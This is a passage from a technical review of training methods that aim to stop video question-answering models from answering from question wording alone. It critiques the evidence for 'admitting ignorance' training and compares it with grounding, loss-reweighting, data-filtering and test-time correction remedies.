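| Perturbed | The lure only | 0.05 | 3.06 |

The rule handles displaced questions almost perfectly without using any video frames. It fails on perturbed questions because the lure still fits them. For example, "crawling" suits a question about a dog as well as one about a baby. Li and colleagues' reasons for their option sets therefore hold for perturbed questions, but for displaced ones neither the random options nor the lure prevents the model from answering from the text alone.

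The size of the problem should depend on the dataset. Every question in TGIF-Action and TGIF-Transition asks what someone does, so if the random options come from the same dataset, most are probably actions and would suit the question about as well as the originals. NExT-QA mixes questions about causes, places, numbers and actions, so a random option will often be of the wrong kind. A video language model that reads all the options in one prompt can also detect when one option suits the question and four do not, which reveals perturbed questions as well. Li and colleagues also applied their method to a model of this type, VideoLLaMA2.

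They argue that a model doesn't need to distinguish between an answer that is missing from the options and one that can't be inferred from the video, because their altered questions have both faults. This makes the result hard to interpret. Miyai and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-34B on each fault separately. When trained only on unrelated options, it detected 96.1% of unrelated options but just 32.0% of wrong images. When trained only on wrong images, it detected 94.7% of unrelated options and 95.8% of wrong images. A model can thus learn to reject bad options while learning little about whether the question fits the picture. The experiment doesn't show which skill a model learns when either would work, but the research on learning speeds suggests it would be the easier one.

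The open-ended format avoids this problem because it has no option sets. Displacement leaves almost no text clues in this format, because the same question appears in training both with its own video, where the model should answer, and with other videos, where it should not. The model needs the frames to tell the two cases apart. The rule that exempts general questions such as "What is the man doing?" leaves a small clue, since a model could learn that questions of this form always have an answer.

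In either format, a model may be able to recognize perturbed questions by their wording. If the program often changes "2 times" to "5 times", and few original questions mention five, the phrase alone predicts "not given". Altered image captions have had the same problem. *SugarCrepe* (2023) reported that on nearly all existing benchmarks, models that judge only whether a sentence is plausible or grammatical were better at picking the unaltered caption than leading models that also had the image. Many of the altered captions were clumsy or made no sense. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) guard against this with a perplexity audit in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and similar values for original and altered captions suggest that wording doesn't distinguish them. The same check would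 work for perturbed questions.

In at least one attempt to teach abstention, the model learned to rely on text clues of this kind. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 questions about videos of indoor scenes that a robot should decline, and paired them with an equal number that it could answer. Fine-tuning on such questions raised the accuracy with which Qwen2.5-VL-7B told the two apart from 59.6% to 86.5%. Accuracy was 85.9% with random visual input, 86.5% for a version fine-tuned on text alone, and 85.9% for a simple classifier based on word counts, so the video contributed essentially nothing. Words such as "who" and "design" strongly influenced the response, and the fine-tuned model gave the same reply to "What shape is the mirror?" whether the room had one mirror or several.

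People wrote these questions to be unanswerable, unlike displaced ones, and some, such as whether a painting is beautiful, are unanswerable in any room. A model is right to decline those based on the wording alone. The result shows how easily a model can learn abstention from text, but it doesn't establish that Li and colleagues' models did. Wu and colleagues recommend using identical questions with different scenes, which displacement already does in the open-ended format.

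Altered questions don't always carry text clues, either. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) used 10,000 image-question pairs from UNK-VQA, a dataset in which either the image or the question was altered and people then judged whether the pair still had an answer. For each type of alteration, the study used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable pairs, so traces of editing could not predict the label. A simple classifier, trained on the question's representation inside a model with fixed weights, ranked an answerable pair above an unanswerable one 51.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Near-chance performance is desirable from text alone, but classifiers that also used the image did no better than about 54%, so the method may have been too weak to find clues of any kind. A convincing result would combine chance performance without the image and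 good performance with it.

The decisive test of whether "not given" answers can be learned from the text alone is to train a copy of the model on the same original and altered questions, with the same option sets but no video. If the copy answers "not given" about equally often for altered and original test questions, the text doesn't help identify the altered ones. If it does so for 90% of the altered questions and 5% of the originals, the model can learn most of the exercise without the video. Li and colleagues measured how often their models decline altered questions with the video present, which doesn't show whether the text alone would have been enough.

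Even a large gap would show only that the clue exists. To test whether the fully trained model relies on it, one can keep a question with its own options, add "not given", and swap in an unrelated video. The text then looks ordinary, and only the frames reveal the mismatch. A model that chooses "not given" for displaced questions with random options, but picks another option here, has learned to judge the options rather than check the video.

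The same construction could replace the current one in training. If a displaced question kept its own answer options, its text would be identical to that of the unaltered example it came from. The options would also include the answer a shortcut would predict, such as "smile" for the girl in red, and the loss would begin to penalize the model for guessing it.

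## Does this training raise accuracy by breaking the shortcut?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned InternVideo twice on each of six datasets, once with only the original questions and once with some of them displaced or perturbed to teach it to admit ignorance. Both versions then answered the same unaltered test questions, and the second version scored higher on every dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Admitting-ignorance training (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
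|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGIF-Action | 95.2 | 97.1 | 1.9 | 40% |
| TGIF-Transition | 97.1 | 98.8 | 1.7 | 59% |
| NExT-QA | 54.6 | 56.5 | 1.9 | 4% |
| TGIF-FrameQA | 71.8 | 73.1 | 1.3 | 5% |
| MSVD-QA | 55.5 | 56.7 | 1.2 | 3% |
| MSRVTT-QA | 46.4 | 47.5 | 1.1 | 2% |

The gains are similar in percentage points, but the training removed about half of the remaining errors on the two template-based tasks and at most 5% elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that the method helps most where questions and answers are strongly correlated, and that the larger datasets have weaker correlations. Zhong and colleagues say TGIF-QA has "serious language bias", which fits their first point. Dataset size explains little, since MSRVTT-QA has nearly five times as many questions as MSVD-QA and gained almost as much. Li and colleagues also swapped the crucial words by hand on the template tasks, so the difference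 could also come from better altered questions.

The method also helped other models. Li and colleagues applied it to HQGA, an older graph-based model without video-text pretraining, to three sizes of the pretrained model All-in-one, and to two sizes of InternVideo. All 24 comparisons across four datasets showed a gain, from 0.7 to 2.4 points. The average gain was 1.4 points on multiple-choice questions and 1.2 on open-ended ones.

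### How solid are the gains?

Li and colleagues report one accuracy for each model and dataset, with no repeated runs or error bars. Chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 24 comparisons, even though the comparisons share models and data. It could more easily explain the smaller differences between variants of the method.

Tuning probably contributed to the gain in accuracy. The ordinary version used the settings InternVideo's developers suggest, while Li and colleagues tuned the share and mix of altered questions for each dataset. Accuracy typically varied by 0.4 to 0.8 points across the values they tried, which is a fair part of a gain of one or two points.

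Some gains shrink or vanish when measured against published scores instead of the reruns by Li and colleagues. The model's own paper, *InternVideo* (2022), reports 47.1% on MSRVTT-QA and 72.2% on TGIF-FrameQA, slightly above the reruns, which reduces the gains from 1.1 and 1.3 points to 0.4 and 0.9. For HQGA, the survey by Zhong and colleagues lists 85.6% on TGIF-Transition, 61.3% on TGIF-FrameQA and 41.2% on MSVD-QA. After the new training, HQGA reached 85.3%, 58.2% and 41.2%, so it did not beat its published score on any of the three. It did beat its published score on TGIF-Action, with 78.0% against 76.9%. A rerun is normally the fairer baseline, because both versions then share the same code and data processing. But the HQGA rerun on TGIF-FrameQA was nearly 4 points below the published score, and a model that far below its published score may be easy to improve by almost any means.

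Other baselines were not rerun. Li and colleagues mark their reruns with an asterisk, but the open-ended baseline scores for the base-sized All-in-one have none and equal the figures in *All in One* (2022), 64.2% on TGIF-FrameQA and 46.5% on MSVD-QA. The largest open-ended gain, 2.2 points for this model on TGIF-FrameQA, is therefore the difference between a model that Li and colleagues trained and one that other people trained. For the small version, their training raised accuracy on the same task from a baseline of 62.5% to 63.3%, which is still below the 64.0% baseline that *All in One* reports. The InternVideo results are the cleanest because all six baselines are reruns.

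The comparison with a video language model is the weakest. VideoLLaMA2-7B went from 53.4% to 53.9% on MVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, and from 71.7% to 72.3% on MSVD-QA. The starting scores match those *VideoLLaMA 2* (2024) reports for the released model, tested with eight frames per video and without fine-tuning on either benchmark. Li and colleagues fine-tuned this model on data that included altered questions, but they report no results for a copy fine-tuned the same way with unaltered questions. The gains could therefore come from the extra training alone. They are also smaller than the effects of changing the number of frames. In *VideoLLaMA 2*, going from 8 to 16 frames raised the MVBench score by 1.2 points and lowered the MSVD-QA score by 0.8.

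Li and colleagues also tried the method on still images, with two older models, SAN and MCB, and two large collections of questions, VQA v1 and VQA v2. Eleven of the twelve results are gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points. The twelfth, for SAN on the number questions of VQA v2, is a gain from 34.55% to 45.44%. Li and colleagues don't comment on it, and it may well be a misprint, since 35.44% would be a gain of 0.9 points, like the others. All twelve baselines match the scores in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) to the second decimal, so they too seem to be copied.

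### What the ablations test

Li and colleagues tested what their altered questions contribute by replacing them with crude text noise and keeping the original answer as the target. Dropping random words lowered InternVideo's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.8% on TGIF-Action and from 71.8% to 71.2% on TGIF-FrameQA. Switching words around lowered it further, to 94.3% and 70.8%. Noise in the questions is therefore not enough to produce the gain. The experiment does not show whether the model has to detect a mismatch, because no condition paired a meaningless change with the target "not given".

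Another set of ablations varied how many questions the program alters. These used the smaller InternVideo-B.

| Share of altered questions | TGIF-Action | TGIF-Transition | TGIF-FrameQA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 97.0 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| Fixed at 25% | 94.1 | 97.4 | 67.7 | 52.1 |
| Fixed at 50% | 93.3 | 97.4 | 67.5 | 51.2 |
| Fixed at 75% | 92.2 | 96.1 | 66.2 | 50.4 |
| Falling, linear | 94.0 | 97.5 | 67.7 | 51.6 |
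| Falling, exponential | 95.1 | 98.7 | 68.4 | 52.4 |
| Falling, quadratic | 95.3 | 98.4 | 68.2 | 52.7 |

The quadratic schedule, which Li and colleagues adopted, beats every fixed share, but the exponential schedule does better on two of the four datasets. Fixed shares of 25% and 50% still improve on ordinary training, though 50% does so by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Accuracy falls below the baseline only at 75%.

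Li and colleagues interpret the table as support for moving gradually from easy material to hard, but it may instead show that fewer alterations are better. A quadratic schedule that starts from 30% and runs for ten epochs alters 8.6% of the questions on average, while a linear one with the same start alters 13.5%. The lowest fixed share they tried was 25%. Testing a fixed share of about 9% would distinguish between the two explanations.

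Two further ablations test the shortcut directly. One replaces the lure, the old answer that still suits a perturbed question, with another random option. If the gain came from penalizing guesses based on the question's wording, it should mostly disappear. The gain over ordinary training fell only from 1.9 to 1.5 points on TGIF-Action, from 1.7 to 1.4 on TGIF-Transition and from 1.9 to 1.7 on NExT-QA, so about four fifths or more of it remained. NExT-QA kept the most, although its mixed options should make "not given" easier to pick by elimination than on the other two datasets.

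The results for different mixes of alterations also don't favor the shortcut explanation, though this evidence is weak. In multiple choice, mainly the perturbed questions penalize guessing from the wording, yet accuracy on TGIF-Action was highest when 70% of the alterations were displacements. On MSVD-QA, an even mix did best. These differences are small enough that a second run might reverse them.

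### The regularization explanation

None of these results measures the shortcut itself. Li and colleagues report no text-only accuracy before or after training, and no accuracy under a distribution shift. *Neural Reasoning, Fast and Slow, for Video Question Answering* (2019) had already pointed out that earlier work on TGIF-QA, one of the datasets Li and colleagues use, left out text-only tests, and that some published methods scored below a text-only baseline.

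Without such measurements, the gain could come from regularization, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The same dispute arose earlier in research on questions about still images. Much of that research used VQA-CP, a rearrangement of the VQA datasets. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* introduced VQA-CP, grouping the questions by their opening words and their answer and assigning whole groups to either training or testing. In one version, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most common in the test, so a model that relies on the training proportions does badly. The model SAN scored 52.0% on VQA v2 and 25.0% on the rearranged version, and another model, MCB, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

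Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined HINT and SCR, two methods that had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points. Both use human judgments of which parts of an image matter for a question. They compute how sensitive an answer's probability is to each region and penalize the model when it is more sensitive to unimportant regions than to important ones. The gains seemed to show that the models had learned to use the right part of the image.

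Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the importance scores inverted, so that the model learned to respond to the wrong regions, and again with random scores. They then tried a rule that involves no regions at all. On some training questions, an additional loss pushes the score of every answer toward zero, including the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(P, a^*) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

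Here $P$ is the list of predicted scores, $a^*$ is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The table gives their results for HINT and the zero target, averaged over five runs.

| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
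| HINT, inverted scores | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random scores | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| Zero target on 1% of questions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Pointing the model at the wrong regions worked as well as pointing it at the right ones. The same was true of SCR, and the versions did not differ significantly in either method. Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test. With HINT, accuracy on these questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2%, while accuracy on other questions rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods make a model rely less on the proportions of answers in the training data. This raises accuracy when the test proportions are different but lowers it when they are the same, as the last column shows.

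Their result may understate how effective visual grounding can be. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such studies assume the image features contain the relevant object, which they often don't. After correcting for this, they find that the methods can be much more effective. But their objection doesn't explain why random scores gave the same gain, so the gain is not evidence that grounding itself matters.

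A second study, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), tested something much closer to displacement. It paired each training question with its own image and again with a random one. On the random pair, an additional loss, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the probability of the original answer. If the baby question comes with a picture of a street, training makes "crying" less likely. Li and colleagues also train on mismatched pairs, but they change the question instead of the picture, and they reward "not given" where Teney and colleagues only penalize the original answer.

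| Method, trained on VQA-CP | Unshifted questions | Shifted test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Random images, $\lambda = 5$ | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| Random images, $\lambda = 12$ | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Random answers, reversed proportions | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |

With the larger weight, accuracy rises by 16.6 points on the shifted test and falls by 10.5 on unshifted questions. The rise is little evidence that the training broke the shortcut, because a program that ignores the image does about as well as the trained model on yes/no questions (last row). The program looks up the question's opening words and draws an answer at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. Accuracy in the column of other answers is harder to raise by such guessing, and there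 the smaller weight gains 2.0 points, which Teney and colleagues accept as a possible real improvement.

### How well does each explanation fit?

Forgetting the training proportions can't explain the gains that Li and colleagues report. Their test sets have roughly the same proportions as their training sets, so forgetting should lower accuracy, as it did in both image studies. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on VQA v2, where the proportions stay the same, random images lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 59.2% with the smaller weight and to 57.2% with the larger one. Li and colleagues report gains on VQA v2 and on every other dataset they tested.

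The same reasoning complicates the shortcut explanation. A shortcut that holds in the test set raises accuracy there, so removing it should lower accuracy unless the model gets better at using the video. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* introduced GVQA, a model designed to resist such shortcuts. It beat SAN by 6.3 points on the shifted test but lost to it by 3.8 on ordinary VQA v2. Shin and colleagues' projection suppressed the shortcut in video language models and left accuracy on familiar data about the same. So a gain on an ordinary test means that the model now extracts more information from the video or matches it better to the question. Breaking the shortcut might have caused that improvement, but so might ordinary protection against overfitting, which also raises accuracy on new questions from the same source.

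Dropping or switching words did not help, which counts against the broadest version of the regularization explanation, that any disturbance of the text would help. A narrower version, in which the benefit comes from the target, is still possible. On an altered multiple-choice question, the target "not given" pushes down the score of every real option, much as the zero target of Shrestha and colleagues does. They needed only 1% of the training questions for the full effect.

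Several results fit the shortcut explanation poorly. Most of the accuracy gain remains without the lure. All-in-one-S gained 1.6 points on TGIF-Action even though it learned to decline fewer than one in six perturbed questions. Methods that alter the video instead of the question bring HQGA to about the same accuracy. The best evidence for the shortcut explanation is the large reduction in errors on the template tasks, but nobody has measured how much those errors depended on the wording of the questions.

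Better alignment between question and video could explain most of this evidence, even if the shortcut hadn't changed. Training on mismatched pairs gives the model practice in comparing a question with a video, which could help on ordinary questions whether or not the model had been guessing from text. Li and colleagues treat breaking the correlation as the cause of better alignment, but their data can't separate the two.

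### An experiment that would decide

The missing control is a placebo like the random importance scores of Shrestha and colleagues. In the multiple-choice format, the program would select the same share of questions as in the real training, give them the same kind of option sets and make "not given" the correct response, but leave the questions unaltered. Each question would still fit its video, so comparing the question with the video would not help the model predict when to decline. If random options reveal the correct response, they would also do so in the placebo. Researchers would train ordinary, placebo and real versions from the same starting weights, tune all three with equal care and repeat each at least five times.

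They would then run every model on an ordinary test and on one with changed answer proportions. Teney and colleagues insist on using the same trained model for both tests, since retraining it for the ordinary one can hide a loss of accuracy. They also warn against choosing settings by their score on the shifted test. The second test is needed because, in the earlier example, a model that always answers "crying" for babies would be right 70% of the time in training but only 30% after the reversal.

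| Model | Accuracy, training proportions | Accuracy, reversed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Video signal right 60% of the time, model always answers "crying" | 70% | 30% |
| Same signal, model forgets the proportions | 60% | 60% |
| Signal improves to 75%, model follows it | 75% | 75% |

Better alignment adds 5 points on the ordinary test and 45 on the shifted one. A model that forgets the proportions also does well on the shifted test, but it loses 10 points on the ordinary one. A model that improves on both tests has therefore learned to use the video better. The placebo tests whether practice with mismatched pairs caused the improvement. If the placebo version improves as much, the gain comes from regularization.

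Text-only accuracy would be a useful third measurement, though not decisive on its own, if the test offers no "not given" option. With that option, a model could score lower just by declining to answer, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on VideoMME.

Researchers could test whether the training weakens the shortcut in particular by checking which errors it corrects. Xiao and colleagues found that more than half of a video model's errors on NExT-QA matched the choice of a model without video. If half of the ordinary model's errors match in this way, training that corrects errors regardless of their cause would make about half of its corrections among them, while training that breaks the shortcut should make clearly more than half there. This comparison requires only the video models' saved answers and those of a text-only model trained on the same questions.

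## How do other remedies for the shortcut compare?

Admitting-ignorance training changes the questions a model trains on. Other remedies change the video, the loss or the selection of training data, or correct the trained model while it answers. Few studies compare them under the same conditions. Li and colleagues tested their method against three that change the video, all on the older model HQGA, and found little difference between most of them. Shin and colleagues tested their projection method against two changes to the loss, and it suppressed the shortcut far better than either. Other comparisons must draw on studies with different models and measures.

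### Changing the video

*Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Yicong Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes IGV, a method that trains the model to find the clips that matter for the question and ignore the rest. (Haopeng Li, who led the work on admitting ignorance, was on a different team.) In the paper's example, a model is asked what a man is doing in a video of him jumping on a running track. The model may rely on the background and answer "race", because most training videos that show a track have that answer.

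The method cuts each video into 16 clips. An added module compares each clip with the question and sorts it into a relevant set $c$ or an irrelevant set $t$. Nobody labels the clips, so the module has to learn the sorting from the overall loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{XE}\big(f(c,Q),\,a^*\big) + \lambda_1\,\text{KL}\big(f(t,Q),\,u\big) + \lambda_2\,\text{KL}\big(f(v^*,Q),\,f(c,Q)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's distribution over the answers, XE is cross-entropy, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another.

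- The answer loss requires the relevant clips to lead to the correct answer.
- The uniform loss requires the irrelevant clips, paired with the same question, to give every answer the same probability, as in the uniform distribution $u$.
- The consistency loss uses a mixed video $v^*$, in which clips from other videos replace the irrelevant ones. The prediction should stay the same as with the relevant clips alone.

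For test questions, the model uses only the clips it considers relevant.

Suppose the irrelevant clips show an empty hallway, and the model still answers "What is the baby doing?" with a probability of 0.6 for "crying" and 0.1 for each of four other answers. The uniform loss is then 0.38, and it falls to zero when all five answers have a probability of 0.2. An empty hallway contains no evidence about the baby, so the guess probably came from the question. The uniform loss therefore penalizes question-answer shortcuts as well as background ones, which makes IGV an exception to Haopeng Li and colleagues' objection that methods of this kind leave the link from question to answer in place. In the open-ended format, IGV acts on the question-answer shortcut more directly than their loss, which does not act on the answer probabilities when a question is completely mismatched.

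Yicong Li and colleagues measured what each loss contributes, using two models and two datasets. Selecting clips with the answer loss alone changed accuracy by −1.3 to +0.7 points compared with ordinary training. Adding the uniform loss raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.8 points, and also adding the consistency loss brought the total gain over ordinary training to between 2.0 and 4.7 points. But none of the three losses penalizes selecting too many clips. If the module marked every clip as relevant, the model would automatically satisfy the consistency loss and could keep using the track.

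*Equivariant and Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (2022), from the same team, extends IGV to EIGV by adding the reverse requirement that the prediction should change when the question or the relevant clips change. EIGV also uses contrastive learning to separate the representations of videos that support the answer from those of videos that don't. *Causal Understanding For Video Question Answering* (2024) builds on EIGV by blending two videos and requiring the prediction to change in proportion. TIGV, from *Transformer-Empowered Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (2023), is a version of IGV built on the Transformer architecture.

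Haopeng Li and colleagues applied all three to HQGA. The last column gives the average gain over ordinary training.

| Training of HQGA | TGIF-Action | TGIF-Transition | TGIF-FrameQA | MSVD-QA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 39.7 | – |
| IGV | 77.5 | 84.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| EIGV | 77.9 | 85.2 | 58.0 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| TIGV | 78.1 | 85.1 | 58.4 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
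| Admitting ignorance | 78.0 | 85.3 | 58.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

The differences of 0.1 points on TGIF-Action mean nothing. Suppose two versions of HQGA disagree on a share $d$ of the test questions, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

If $d$ is 10%, reducing this to 0.1 points takes 100,000 test questions. TGIF-QA has 165,165 questions across all its tasks, including the training data. Retraining the same model with a different random seed adds further variation, which the table doesn't show because each entry is a single result. In experiments by Shin and colleagues with a different model, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across three seeds.

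Judging by the table, none of the top three methods is likely to have a large advantage. IGV trails admitting-ignorance training by 0.5 to 0.7 points on all four datasets, which may be a real difference. But Haopeng Li and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and had more reason to tune their own method. IGV also raised accuracy much more in its own paper, by 3.1 to 4.7 points on MSVD-QA, though it started from weaker models that scored 34.6 to 36.1%. With IGV, the best of those models reached 40.8%, close to the 40.5% that HQGA reached with IGV, so IGV may add less to a stronger model.

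Methods with similar accuracy may correct different errors. One could remove a background shortcut while another improves how the model matches words to frames. The clearest advantage of admitting-ignorance training is its simplicity. It changes only the data and at most one output, while IGV, EIGV and TIGV need extra modules and several passes over the video features.

### Changing the loss

Several remedies that change the loss, such as RUBi (2019) and Counterfactual VQA (2021), come from research on still images and use a second model that sees only the question. This model shows how well an answer can be predicted from the wording alone, and training then rewards the main model less for producing that answer. Counterfactual VQA also subtracts the question's direct effect when the model answers.

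Learned-Mixin +H, or LMH, belongs to the same family, and Shin and colleagues adapted it to video. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the text alone. Its probabilities $p_b$ then enter the training of the main model, whose own probabilities are $p_m$:

$$p(a) \propto p_m(a \mid V, Q)\; p_b(a \mid Q)^{\,g}$$

The loss applies to the combined $p(a)$, in which a learned gate $g$ sets the weight of the text-only model. After training, the main model answers alone.

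The baby example shows why this should help. Suppose 70% of the babies are crying and the rest are laughing. The text-only model has learned these proportions, the main model is undecided at 50% each, and $g$ is 1. The combined probabilities are then 70% and 30%. The gradient on the correct answer has size $1-p$, so it is 0.3 for a crying baby and 0.7 for a laughing one. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two pulls are equal:

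$$0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

They cancel, so the main model can lower its loss only by learning to tell the babies apart in the video, not by learning that "crying" is common.

Shin and colleagues also tested mDPO, which uses preference training to make the model favor the correct option over a wrong one. It also trains the model to give the correct option a higher probability with the full video than with at least four fifths of the frames blacked out. The table compares both with the projection method, VETO, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Something-Something v2, where random guessing scores 25.7%.

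| Training | Accuracy with video | Text-only accuracy | Cost of one epoch, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6 | 49.8 | 1.00 |
| LMH | 83.4 | 32.6 | 5.05 |
| mDPO | 87.0 | 45.3 | 3.18 |
| VETO | 89.2 | 25.3 | 1.06 |

LMH removes more than half of the rise in text-only accuracy but lowers accuracy with the video by 6 points. mDPO lowers it less but leaves most of the shortcut in place. VETO does better than either on both measures.

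The comparison is somewhat unfair to LMH. Its result comes from a single run, and the weight on one loss term is the value published for the image dataset VQA-CP. The table also covers only familiar data, where a shortcut still helps, while methods like LMH are meant for data where it doesn't. LMH's extra compute also looks worse than it is, because most of it comes from training the text-only model once. Over ten epochs, LMH would take about 1.4 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

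The image methods closest to displacement train on mismatched pairs. Teney and colleagues paired questions with random images and penalized each question's original answer, which lowered accuracy on ordinary tests, whereas Haopeng Li and colleagues report gains on such tests. The difference may come from the training targets. If "crying" is the original answer to 70% of the baby questions, the penalty on mismatched pairs lowers the score of "crying" most often, which weakens a useful expectation. In open-ended question answering, training to admit ignorance uses a separate output for "unknown", so it can teach the model to notice a mismatch without lowering the scores of common answers.

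### Filtering the training data

Zhang and colleagues, who audited the video benchmarks, also tried filtering the training data to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. They started with Video-R1-260K, which has 116,248 questions about videos and 146,823 about images. GPT-5-mini tried to answer all 263,071 without the video or image, and they kept the 181,710 it got wrong.

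They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight responses, and each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ that depends mainly on whether its answer is correct. The update makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of the eight responses are right and earn a reward of 1, each of them has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong response has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Filtering out questions that the model always guesses correctly therefore makes little difference. Filtering matters more when the model sometimes guesses correctly, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer based on the video.

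The next table gives average accuracy on VideoMME, VideoMMMU and MMVU. In each cell, the first number covers all questions and the second only those that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text.

| Frames | Original model | Video-R1, trained on the full set | Trained on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 / 42.9 | 52.0 / 41.7 | 56.8 / 45.2 |
| 32 | 56.1 / 44.4 | 53.9 / 43.1 | 58.5 / 47.6 |
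| 64 | 57.2 / 46.3 | 53.3 / 42.9 | 59.5 / 47.9 |

The filtered model beats Video-R1 by 4.8 to 6.2 points on all questions and by 3.5 to 5.0 on those that need the video. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the filtering, but Video-R1 is another team's model and differs in more than its data, since it had a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. That round could explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training, and it scored 2.1 to 3.7 points below the original model. Using the same training method on the filtered set and on a random sample of the same size would isolate the effect of the filtering.

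The lead also comes mostly from one benchmark. With 64 frames, the filtered model is ahead of Video-R1 by 2.2 points on VideoMME, 4.0 on VideoMMMU and 12.4 on MMVU. Of the three, MMVU has the most questions that models can answer from the text alone, so a large gain there is weak evidence of better video understanding.

Filtered training improves on the original model by 2.2 to 2.4 points on all questions and by 1.6 to 3.2 on those that need the video, so the gain isn't consistently larger where the video matters. The training also preserved the model's ability to use additional frames but didn't noticeably add to it. Between 16 and 64 frames, accuracy rises by 2.7 points with filtered training and by 2.6 in the original model. Zhang and colleagues argue that filtered training helps the model use additional frames, but they base this on a comparison with Video-R1, whose accuracy hardly improves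 over the same range.

Stricter filtering brought no clear benefit. Zhang and colleagues removed the questions that at least two of three models could answer from the text alone. One version kept 160,837 questions and scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on average than the simple filter. A stricter version kept 147,850 and scored 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than the simple filter. The researchers suspect that the strictest filter left too little variety.

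These results don't necessarily conflict with Shin and colleagues' finding that a shortcut formed even after they filtered their data, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues report the trained model's accuracy with the video but not its text-only accuracy. Better accuracy with the video doesn't rule out a new shortcut, since Shin and colleagues found that the two accuracies rose together on Something-Something. Shin and colleagues have no model trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so filtering may still have weakened their shortcut.

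The training methods differ too. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct option on every question, even when the model would never have chosen it, so the model can learn any pattern in the correct options. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. Zhang and colleagues also trained far less. They list 700 steps on eight processors, with one question per processor at each step, which is at most 5,600 questions, or 3% of the filtered set. Shin and colleagues made up to ten passes through about 57,000 questions, with a learning rate 100 times as high. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because a shortcut formed with as few as 1,000 questions in Shin and colleagues' experiments.

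The data probably matter as well. A program built the options for Something-Something from a small set of templates, so a single pattern is useful across many questions, whereas Video-R1-260K draws on many kinds of questions. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned on NExT-QA and STAR, which have freer wording, text-only accuracy rose by 8.1 and 11.6 points, compared with 30.5 on Something-Something. The shortcut was smaller on these two datasets but still formed after filtering, as it had on Something-Something.

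Both filters remove only the questions a model can guess before training, but the shortcut consists of what it learns to guess during training. Brown and colleagues' diagnostic could be a better filter if it were used to remove the questions that a text-only model answers correctly after training on the rest of the data. This would catch patterns that a model misses before training, but it would require an extra round of training. It would also remove some good questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues' filter already has this problem because it gives the model a single try, while Shin and colleagues reduce it by removing only questions that the model gets right three times in a row.

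### Correcting the model at test time

The last kind of remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes CLEAR, which runs the model on three versions of the same question. The full version includes frames sampled from the whole video, and the question-only version includes no frames. The salient version includes only the few clips that the question's words attend to most, which may look relevant without settling the answer.

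In each run, the method records the model's internal state at the last word before the answer. With $h_f$, $h_q$ and $h_s$ for the full, question-only and salient versions, it replaces the full state with

$$\tilde h = h_f + \alpha\,(h_f - h_q) + \alpha\,(h_f - h_s)$$

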